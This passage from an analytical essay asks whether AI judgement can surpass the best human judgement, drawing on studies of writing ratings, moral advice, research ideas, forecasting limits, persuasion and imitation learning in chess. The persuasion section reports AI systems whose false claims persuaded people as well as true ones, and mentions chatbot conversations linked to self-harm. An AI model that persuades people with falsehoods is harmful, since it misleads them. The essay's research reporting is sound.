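| Readers and question | Chose the AI, instructions only | Chose the AI, after training on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Expert writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
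| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The paper mostly reports these preferences as odds ratios, from which the percentages in the first column are calculated. The ratios make the preferences look stronger. For example, the experts' 74 per cent appears as 8.16, because the paper divides the odds of choosing the AI's passage (0.74/0.26 = 2.85) by the odds of choosing the human's (0.26/0.74 = 0.35).

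Before the extra training, general readers liked the AI's prose, while the experts firmly rejected it. The general readers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues measure agreement with κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). On which passage was better written, κ was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for the general readers. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, two experts agreed about 70 per cent of the time and two general readers about 54 per cent.

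The extra training removed many of the clichés that had helped the experts recognise machine prose. Detection software identified 97 per cent of the earlier AI passages but only 3 per cent of the later ones. The experts had just shown that they could resist slick writing, so their change of mind can't be dismissed as a taste for it.

However, the task left out much of what makes a novelist good. The instructions described in detail what happened in a real passage by the author, so the writers and the models only had to decide how to tell a scene that someone else had invented. They also did not have to sustain a plot for 300 pages, which Chakrabarty and colleagues say the models could not yet do on their own.

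### What raters reward

People choosing between two answers may be swayed by how well each one reads. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead, according to The Decoder. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults who weren't told the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by undergraduates. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style. Length can also help, because a longer answer has more room for something the rater was hoping to find. But in the study of law professors, differences in length, clarity and other features of the text explained only part of the AI's advantage, according to the abstract reprinted in Reason's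 *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins*.

Agreement is harder to separate from quality. In another experiment by Dillion and colleagues, 501 Americans agreed with an older model's moral judgements more often than with other people's. Someone who thinks lying to a dying parent is wrong will consider an adviser who says so more correct. If everyone rates this way, the highest score goes to the adviser whose answers most closely match what the raters already believe.

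This limits what ratings can detect. Suppose a firm should pay $100 million for a rival, but the expert rating the advice thinks $70 million is right. An adviser who says $75 million will look sound to him, and one who says $100 million will look reckless. The second adviser can still get the higher rating by explaining her reasons, since it is often easier to follow an argument than to think of it. But if the expert can't follow her argument, he can't tell whether her advice is an insight or a blunder. For example, professionals who rated Go moves by what they would have played might well have preferred DeepMind's network trained on expert games to the stronger AlphaGo Zero.

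The human authors may also have had other aims. Appiah writes for newspaper readers, who may want to be entertained as well as advised, while the raters judged only the advice. The creative writers earned $75 per passage for imitating another writer. They could take as long as they liked, but few people do their best work on an exercise that will never appear under their name. GDPval is better in this respect, because its human entries are based on work that professionals do for a living.

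Finally, averages favour the answer that nobody dislikes. Suppose ten raters score two essays out of 10. Four give the bolder essay 10 and six give it 4, while all ten give the safer essay 7. The safer essay wins on average (7 to 6.4) and would win a vote by six to four, even though only the bolder essay received any 10s. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, describes ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Writing like that can earn a high average rating even if it is unlikely to make a great novel. Rating answers one at a time also hides how alike they are, and the same paper cites earlier research which found that relying on AI makes creative writing less varied overall.

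A benchmark can have the same bias. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares sentences proposed by language models with those of human judges. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, it uses the judges' average as a benchmark. All the models came closer to this average than the judges did, and the paper suggests that the models can therefore be more accurate than the judges.

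A model can be closer than the judges to their average sentence and still be further from the just one. Suppose three judges give a man 3, 5 and 7 years, and a model gives him 6. The judges' sentences differ from their mean of 5 years by an average of 1.3 years, and the model's differs by only 1. But if the just sentence was 3 years, the judges were wrong by an average of 2 years and the model by 3. The study shows that the models are less erratic than the judges, which is a virtue in sentencing, but a judge who is wiser than her colleagues would score badly on the same test because her sentences would differ from theirs.

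Much of the research on machine ethics has this limitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the subject and found that evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.

### Carrying out the ideas

Research ideas offer a rare chance to test experts' preferences, because people can carry out the ideas and see how well they work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with ideas for getting better results from language models.

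Forty-nine researchers contributed ideas to a 2024 study that compared them with an AI system's ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Seventy-nine experts reviewed ideas without knowing where they came from, and rated the AI's as more novel, more exciting and more likely to work than the human ones.

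For the second study, the team recruited researchers to turn the ideas into finished projects. Participants named their preferred topics and were randomly assigned an idea from one of those topics, so that nobody could choose the most promising idea. They had three months and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Forty-three finished, 24 with an AI idea and 19 with a human one. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether the ideas came from an AI or a human, and gave each project four or five reviews.

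The table shows the average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas before and after the work was done.

| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure. The human ideas lost 0.63 points on the overall score and hardly changed on the other three measures. Comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation in quality between ideas, so 43 projects were enough to show that the AI ideas' scores fell further (p-values from 0.001 to 0.025).

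The experiment shows that the experts had overrated the AI's ideas, but it leaves open whether the human ideas were better in the end. The human ideas scored higher on all four measures, though none of the differences was statistically significant when Si and colleagues treated each project as one observation. Most became significant when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

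Before the projects began, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve publication if the experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, they could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before.

Some AI proposals had also promised more than a small project could deliver. One planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer singled this out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the rater instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Six of the 24 projects proposed by AI dropped human raters in this way, and none of those proposed by humans did. Leaving out those six did not change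 the conclusions.

The fall in novelty is the strangest result, because an idea's novelty does not depend on whether it works. The AI proposals may have sounded newer than they were. The way the system chose them could have contributed, since picking the most impressive of thousands of proposals favours those that look better than they are. Developers who train chatbots on people's preferences risk selecting for appeal in the same way.

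The model is old, and all the ideas concerned techniques for prompting language models, so scores may fall by a different amount for newer systems or in other sciences. These limits matter less for the result about the raters, who were experts working in their own field. Their first scores were mostly only weakly related to their later ones. For the AI ideas, higher excitement scores at the start went with somewhat lower ones at the end.

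### When no outcome will ever come

The second round of scores also came from raters, but their judgement deserves more trust because they had seen the results. The experiment therefore supports relying on better-informed preferences, not abandoning preferences altogether. No experiment can show whether a woman should tell her brother about their father's affair. If such questions have true answers, the preferences of thoughtful people who know the facts are some of the best evidence about them, and those preferences may be the only standard available if there are no true answers.

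Hiding whether a text came from a human or an AI removes one obvious prejudice. In their main study, Meincke and colleagues asked 642 people whose help they would want with the newspaper's dilemmas. Before seeing any advice, 72.6 per cent preferred a human expert to an AI. Among people who read both pieces of advice, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3 per cent when they were not. The texts were the same, so the labels alone raised the human's share by about seven points. But raters can often guess a hidden source. Many of Dillion's participants recognised the AI's advice, and in GDPval one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

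Expert raters help when their training lets them see faults that others miss, as the creative writers did with clichés, but they can't correct an error that their whole profession shares. Taking more time also helps, and studies differ widely in how much they require. In their pilot study, Meincke and colleagues discarded a response only if it came within 20 seconds of the dilemma appearing. The reviewers of the finished research projects spent an average of 52 minutes on each, with the code and results in front of them.

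Blind tests hide whether a person or a machine made the judgement, and for some decisions people may have good reason to care about that. Posner doubts that AI will replace judges, partly because it can't reliably explain its decisions. He says that in a case that could go either way, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". A litigant who agrees with him could prefer the machine's opinion in a blind test and still reasonably want a person to decide her case.

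## Is there room above the best human judgement?

A machine can surpass people only where they fall short of the best possible judgement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that in many matters of judgement people already come close to that limit. In their view, the many mistakes people still make are mostly due to chance, which a machine could not predict either.

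*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, argues that few real tasks leave room for a machine to far outdo people. It accepts chess as one exception, which it attributes to human limitations such as speed. In many other areas, it argues, irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible judge would make, because the outcome is partly random or the needed information does not exist.

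Narayanan and Kapoor named two areas where others could test this. They predicted that AI would "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, calls both predictions baseless.

The human standard in these predictions is demanding because it includes teams of trained people with simple automated tools. Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people with AI's help. According to the response, this is true by construction, because every improvement in AI then also counts as an improvement in people, and in chess the human partner stopped contributing anything around 2013. Both objections are fair, but they don't apply to the two predictions, because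 "simple automated tools" presumably excludes the AI systems being tested.

The forecasting prediction has held so far. The best systems are roughly level with superforecasters, as we would expect if both were close to a limit. But a system that was still improving would also pass through the human level at some point, so parity in 2026 is consistent with both explanations.

### Error that nobody can remove

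Suppose an event has a probability q of happening and a forecaster says p. Her average Brier score will be

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is her own error, which is zero if she forecasts exactly q. The second doesn't depend on her forecast, so no forecast can reduce it. If q is 0.7, the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the same minimum as in the earlier example of Brier scores, and forecasting 0.8 raises the average score only to 0.22.

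Someone who always says 0.8 in such cases is wrong about the odds by ten percentage points, yet a rival who knew the odds perfectly would score less than 5 per cent better. Detecting that difference with the usual 5 per cent significance threshold and 80 per cent power would take about 660 independent questions of this kind, and the Metaculus contest in spring 2026 had 99. A machine could therefore be much better than people at estimating the odds and still get nearly the same score.

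The irreducible part of the error also depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose the events with an average probability of 0.7 are a mixture, half with a probability of 0.9 and half with 0.5. Someone who can tell them apart will have an average squared error of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, below the supposed minimum of 0.21. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) criticises the classic division of error into reducible and irreducible parts on similar grounds.

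Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of uncertainty that more information can remove. In early 2025, astronomers thought an asteroid called YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true odds were always either 0 or 100 per cent, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the risk of nuclear war in the next decade, which they think further observation is unlikely to resolve.

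*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that we understand too little to tell how random the world is. Its best example is working out a protein's shape, where people's accuracy had stalled at about 40 per cent before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. This shows that a long plateau in human performance is poor evidence of a natural limit. But a protein's shape already exists to be discovered, while the result of an election three years away may depend on decisions nobody has made yet.

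### Sport, films and family life

The limits of prediction are easier to study where events happen often. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared forecasts from betting and prediction markets with those from very simple formulas for more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

Their football formula gives the home team a probability of winning of 0.58 + (A − B)/2, where A and B are the shares of their last 16 games that the home and visiting teams have won. If the home team has won 12 and the visitors 6, the probability is 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.375)/2 = 0.77. The formula leaves out injuries, the weather and who is playing. Their film formula used the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before release.

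The table shows each method's typical error (root mean squared error). The film results were on a logarithmic scale, so the table gives them as the factor by which a forecast of opening-weekend revenue was typically too high or too low.

| Method | Football: winning margin | Films: opening revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The same forecast every time | 14.5 points | a factor of 6.7 |
| Simple formula | 13.7 points | a factor of 2.0 |
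| Market | 13.3 points | a factor of 1.9 |

The market's error was only 3 per cent smaller than the formula's for football and 6 per cent smaller for films. A crowd of football enthusiasts came within 1 per cent of the market. Goel and colleagues concluded that a few facts provide nearly all the predictive power and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, has since used these results to argue that AI forecasters will level off near the human level. Scott Alexander replied in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, that a small gain on such a scale can be large in substance. Knowing which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the typical miss by 0.8 points. The market reduced it by another 0.4, so whatever the bettors knew was worth half as much as knowing who was on the field. (Alexander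 calls these percentage points, but they are points in the game. The ratio is the same.)

This is a good answer for football but not for films. On the logarithmic scale, the number of screens and searches reduced the error by 1.21, from 1.90 to 0.69. The bettors' extra knowledge reduced it by only another 0.04, about a thirtieth as much. If the market expected a film to take $10 million, an error of typical size would put the real figure at about $5.2 million or $19 million. If the formula made the same forecast, the figures would be about $5 million and $20 million, a difference unlikely to change anybody's plans.

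Alexander also notes that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep teams evenly matched. The football markets' Brier scores were about 0.04 better than those from always forecasting 50 per cent, while Metaculus's professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, do 0.13 better. Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The market still had only a small advantage over the formula in those games.

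The professionals' lead over a coin toss shows how much uncertainty people have already removed from such questions, but not how much more anyone could remove. Alexander estimates how much further AI could go, though he acknowledges that his figures are rough. On his scale, an average person scores about 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. If AI eventually improves on people by as much as markets improved on the simple formulas, it will reach 56. If it improves on Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, by as much as the team claims to have improved on earlier superforecasters, it will reach 65. Both estimates assume that another improvement as large as the earlier ones is possible, which Reeves doubts. Alexander gives about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

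He also suspects that the answers to some questions depend very little on chance. For example, he thinks someone who understood AI and economics perfectly could say with near certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems optimistic, since the answer may also depend on future laws and wars.

Whether a small gain is worth having depends partly on how often someone can use it. A gambler who wins 52 per cent of even-money bets will almost certainly be ahead after 10,000 of them, but a minister who takes three major decisions in her career would hardly notice such an edge. Goel and colleagues therefore doubt that differences of a few per cent matter much in policy or business. But if an AI system advises a million people, a small edge would add up across all their decisions, even if each person makes too few to notice it.

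People's lives may be even harder to predict than football. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), which has Narayanan among its many co-authors, describes a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. Interviews, tests and home visits with 4,242 American families had produced 12,942 facts about each family between a child's birth and the age of nine. The organisers gave 160 research teams this data, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams then tried to predict the outcomes for the other half.

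The organisers scored the predictions by R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the released half. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and someone who predicted the average for every family would score about 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than if every family had been given the average. A formula that used four facts, three about the mother and one earlier measure of the outcome, did nearly as well as the winners and better than many teams.

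The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. This suggests that they had found most of what those methods could extract from the data. The remaining error may still have been reducible, because the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and the teams had only about 2,100 families with known outcomes from which to learn how nearly 13,000 facts mattered. Salganik and colleagues caution that predictability probably varies with the outcome, the data and the group of people.

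The contest shows that a great deal of data and computation can leave a forecaster almost as uncertain as before. These results would be a good reason to doubt an AI system that claimed to know which children would do well at school six years from now. However, the contest did not show that people are close to the limit, because no teacher or social worker made predictions for the same families.

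### A contest of persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to express in terms of error, so being near the limit has to mean that the best human persuaders already change minds about as much as anyone could. The best test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

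In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with a randomly assigned person or AI system that tried to persuade them. They were not told which it was. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, after which participants rated their agreement again. A control group chatted to an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

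| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | none | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | the topics a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 13 or so practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | choice of topics and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
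| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| Six AI models | – | about 12.9 points |

Prizes of up to £1,000 gave the human experts good reason to try. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led them by 4.1 points in the experiment when they faced it again. The gap in the table is smaller because it pools three experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect, and the largest, from a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI average. The AI systems therefore did better than every individual human in these experiments, which resembles Cunningham's strong grade.

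Most of this advantage came from speed. The AI systems replied in under a second with messages of nearly 300 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the average number of factual claims in an AI conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and this number was closely correlated with persuasiveness across the groups.

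The unrestricted AI systems were much more persuasive than the best people, which counts against the view that those people are near the limit of persuasion. The results also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about chess, that machines far outperform people where human speed is the obstacle. The experiment provides no evidence that AI systems are better than a champion debater at choosing what to say when both work at the same speed.

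The prediction has not been refuted, because it was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. People sacrifice nothing by changing their minds about a government policy in an online survey. The fourth experiment came closer to testing the prediction by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier study in which people gave up a £20 bonus, arguing that people often donate to charity voluntarily. They have a point, since someone who gives a pound to help children may be doing what she would want to do on reflection.

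To test this directly, researchers would have to persuade people to do something that really harmed them, such as handing over their savings to a swindler, and no ethics committee would allow it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions several cases in which people harmed themselves or tried to harm others after conversations with chatbots. If the chatbots were partly responsible, the danger is real, but such cases can't disprove the prediction that machines won't be better than skilled human manipulators at this kind of persuasion.

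The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Human persuaders might have an advantage face to face, and the experiments did not include persuaders the participants already knew and trusted, such as a friend or a family doctor.

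A system can also be good at persuading people without being right. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants who heard more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

### What it would mean to be better at ethics

People disagree about how much better than the best human a forecaster could be, but they agree on what being better would mean. In ethics, people also disagree about what being better would mean. Suppose an AI system concludes that people should be free to sell one of their kidneys, and nearly every thoughtful person who considers the question disagrees.

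A moral realist believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a system could be right and everyone else wrong. "Better than any human" means closer to the truth over many questions, as it does in forecasting, and Cunningham's grades apply in principle even though nobody can look up the answers. The realist also has some reason to think that a system could judge much better than we do. Aristotle was among the ablest thinkers of his age, and he defended slavery. If slavery was as wrong then as it is now, the best judgement of his time was badly mistaken, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours had no comparable errors. The truth about kidney sales doesn't depend on chance, so any limit on a system's accuracy would come from a lack of evidence.

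But the realist has to explain what counts as evidence for a moral theory. People usually test a theory against their intuitions about particular cases, and an AI system that does the same will inherit any mistake those intuitions share. If the system rejects the intuitions, the realist needs some other reason to believe that it has found the truth and not merely departed from what people think.

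Other philosophers hold that the right answer is whatever we would accept after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts, unlimited time and no prejudice or confusion. On this view, the system's conclusion about kidneys is in effect a prediction of what we would conclude under those conditions. Nobody has ever finished reflecting in this way, so a machine could judge better than every person who has ever lived, though never better than we would after ideal reflection. If we would still reject kidney sales at that point, the system is wrong, however clever its argument.

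Nobody can score a forecast of what people would conclude after ideal reflection, because ideal reflection never happens. Researchers could try a partial test by recording the system's answer, giving people good information and several weeks to think, and then checking whether their views had moved towards that answer. The system would have to stay out of the discussion. Participants in the persuasion experiments also heard new arguments and changed their minds, but a quarter of an hour of rapid claims, some of them false, is far from ideal reflection.

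Even ideal reflection might not lead everyone to the same view. Suppose 60 people in 100 would come to accept kidney sales and 40 would not, or that their conclusions depended on which arguments they heard first. Then the system would have no single answer to find. It could at most predict what each person would conclude and which disagreements would last.

Someone who denies that there are right answers in ethics can't say that a machine gets closer to them than we do, but he can say that it is better by a standard he cares about. It might contradict itself less than any philosopher, or find a compromise that both sides of a dispute will accept. A machine could be superhuman by either standard, and researchers could measure both. But if he values consistency most and his neighbour cares most about protecting poor people who might feel forced to sell, they could disagree about whether the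 machine is a better moral adviser than a good priest without either being mistaken.

Some philosophers who deny that there are moral facts think we can still call one moral outlook better than another, because doing so expresses our own commitments. On their view, calling a machine wiser than any human partly means endorsing its values. They might come to endorse those values after long experience of the machine's advice, but no measurement could require them to.

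The realist and the person who denies that there are right answers could agree about much of the kidney question, because it depends partly on facts, such as whether payments would shorten waiting lists and how sellers would be living ten years later. Even if ethical questions have no right answers, a system could improve on the best human advice about the law by answering these factual questions better than any doctor or economist, as long as the people asking knew what they wanted the law to achieve.

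## Can a system trained on human judgement exceed its teachers?

Most matters of judgement offer few clear outcomes to learn from but an enormous number of human opinions, so developers usually begin with imitation learning. Psychologists discovered more than fifty years ago that a simplified copy of an expert can be better than the original, although a perfect copy would repeat all her mistakes.

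### A formula that imitates one expert

Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) studied the 29 clinicians from Dawes's example, who had to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each had rated 861 patients on an 11-step scale, knowing only the patient's 11 scores on a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's ratings by weighting these scores. He built the formulas without using the actual diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician they imitated. For the other four, the formula's correlation with the diagnoses was at most 0.01 lower than the clinician's.

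| Who rated the patients | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical formula imitating a clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Best clinician | 0.39 |
| Best formula imitating a clinician | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Goldberg argues that a formula modelled on a clinician can beat him because clinicians get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they rate the same test scores differently on different days. The formula always gives each score the weight the clinician usually gives it. The advantage mostly held for new patients. When Goldberg built the formulas from a seventh of the cases and tested them on the rest, 79 per cent still beat their clinician.

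An equation shows what the formula gains and loses. A judge's correlation with the truth is

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ measures how closely the judge follows his own formula, and Rₑ measures how closely the best formula of this kind follows the truth. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C measures whether the judge's departures from his formula help predict what the best formula misses. Replacing the judge with his formula makes Rₛ equal to 1, which removes the second term and leaves G × Rₑ.

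For the average clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term is 0.24 and the second is about 0.05, which together roughly match the observed 0.28. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Inconsistency therefore lowered the clinician's accuracy by about 0.07, and any insight beyond the formula raised it by only 0.05.

Later reviews found the same pattern across many tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper, combined 78 papers covering 259 settings and almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' average correlation with the truth was 0.55, while the formulas imitating them averaged 0.64. The formulas' figure is probably a little too high, since it does not come from tests on new cases. Most of the settings were laboratory tasks, and the formulas had a smaller advantage when judges had to find the relevant facts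 themselves, as most experts do.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered only tasks that resembled real decisions, and the formulas again did better overall. Their advantage was larger when judgements were checked against an objective outcome than against a test score or somebody's opinion. People did better in some comparisons. Clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from inkblot tests beat their own formulas by 0.14 to 0.17, and managers who predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed beat theirs by 0.08. Presumably these judges used something that a simple weighted sum leaves out, so C was large.

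Consistency may be only part of the explanation. Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even formulas with random weights beat real judges. If so, adding up the relevant facts is a good method for such tasks, and the judge's particular weights matter little. Goldberg's data fit this, since Dawes's equal weights did slightly better on the same patients than the typical formula built from a clinician's ratings. The clinicians' opinions about how much each score should count seem to have added very little beyond the direction in which each score counted.

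The most accurate of the formulas that imitated clinicians beat every clinician. It was built from the ratings of the clinician who ranked third. But Goldberg used the diagnoses to identify this formula and found no reliable way to do so without them, and the clinicians' consistency did not predict their accuracy.

### Five ways to beat the people copied

Goldberg's formulas improved on the clinicians by removing noise, which is also the first of Cunningham's five mechanisms. Noise includes differences between people and variation in one person's judgement from day to day. A system that predicts people's average answer removes much of both. In Goldberg's study, averaging the clinicians' judgements removed so much inconsistency that a formula fitted to the average did no better than the average itself.

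The second mechanism is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a system that predicts how texts continue will write like a hydrologist when given a text on groundwater and like an entomologist when given one on beetles. Hardly anyone is expert in both, so the system can outdo every individual across the two subjects without adding new knowledge to either. This works badly on subjects where the people most eager to write are the least informed. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about people born under Virgo, it listed their supposed traits as fact.

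Interpolation combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Suppose Anna and Ben both know that a flat with a balcony and a lift rents for £1,500 a month. Anna also knows that it would rent for £1,400 without the balcony, and Ben knows that it would rent for £1,350 without the lift. Neither knows the rent for a flat with no balcony and no lift. A system that had learned from both could subtract £100 and £150 from £1,500 to get £1,250, which is right if the two effects add up. Cunningham's more realistic example is translation between two languages that no living person speaks, though he knew of no confirmed case.

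The fourth mechanism depends on priors, the assumptions a learner brings to the evidence. A system might pick up a regularity in people's records that the people missed. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on centuries of astronomical observations. It may repeat the astronomers' theory if asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but follow the pattern in the observations, and give a better answer, if asked to continue the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". He knew of no clear example of a language model beating people this way. The system would also be learning about the world from people's recorded observations, not only from their judgement.

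Finally, people have tacit knowledge, which they use without being able to explain it. An editor may recognise a persuasive opening paragraph but be unable to write one or say what makes it work. A system that had learned to predict her reactions could generate a thousand openings and keep the one it predicts she will like best. It could then write better openings than she can, by her own standard. But nothing in its training would lead it to choose an excellent opening that she would wrongly reject.

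### Why an exact copy cannot win

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved when the first mechanism works and tested it on chess. They use "transcendence" for a model trained by imitation outperforming every person whose work it learned from. Suppose there are k experts, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). Every answer earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after a chess move, and R(f) is the average reward of whoever or whatever answers according to f. A model f̂ transcends its experts if

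R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

This is Cunningham's strong grade, with rewards in place of squared errors.

If every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, a perfect imitator gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities, f̂ = (1/k) Σ fᵢ. Its reward is then the average of their rewards, R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ), which can't exceed the best expert's reward. If three players find the best move 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time, the perfect imitator finds it 50 per cent of the time, less often than the best of the three.

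A model trained to imitate people can exceed them by not imitating them exactly when it answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible continuation and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the probabilities. In the usual version, a continuation with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/τ). A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely continuations.

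The table shows how often a model would find the best move after learning from three players who each find it 40 per cent of the time. In the middle column, each player has a different favourite blunder, which he plays the other 60 per cent of the time, so the model starts with probabilities of 0.4 for the best move and 0.2 for each blunder. In the last column, all three players favour the same blunder, which starts with a probability of 0.6.

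| Temperature | Three different blunders | One shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the most popular answers score higher on average than the best expert's. Their proof also covers a single expert who is usually right but sometimes answers at random. In that case, the method works roughly as Goldberg's formulas did, by keeping what the expert usually does and dropping the lapses.

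Voting can also work when most of the voters don't know the answer. If only one of ten specialists knows the answer to a question with 20 options, and the other nine guess at random, the right answer gets a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145 and each wrong answer gets 0.045. The one specialist decides the vote because the random guesses favour no particular answer.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The first model learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. The models had to predict the text of each game one character at a time. The researchers did not give them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different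 strengths.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1,500. This put the first model nearly 500 points above the best players it had learned from, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of more than 90 per cent in a match against them. The third model did not outperform the players it had learned from.

The researchers used Stockfish to examine the first model's moves. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The average gain in the chance of winning was only about two percentage points per move, and much of it came from large improvements in a few positions. One would expect this if the vote mainly prevented blunders. A weak player may make reasonable moves for most of a game and then lose his queen, but other weak players would make that mistake at different moments,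 so they would tend to outvote him.

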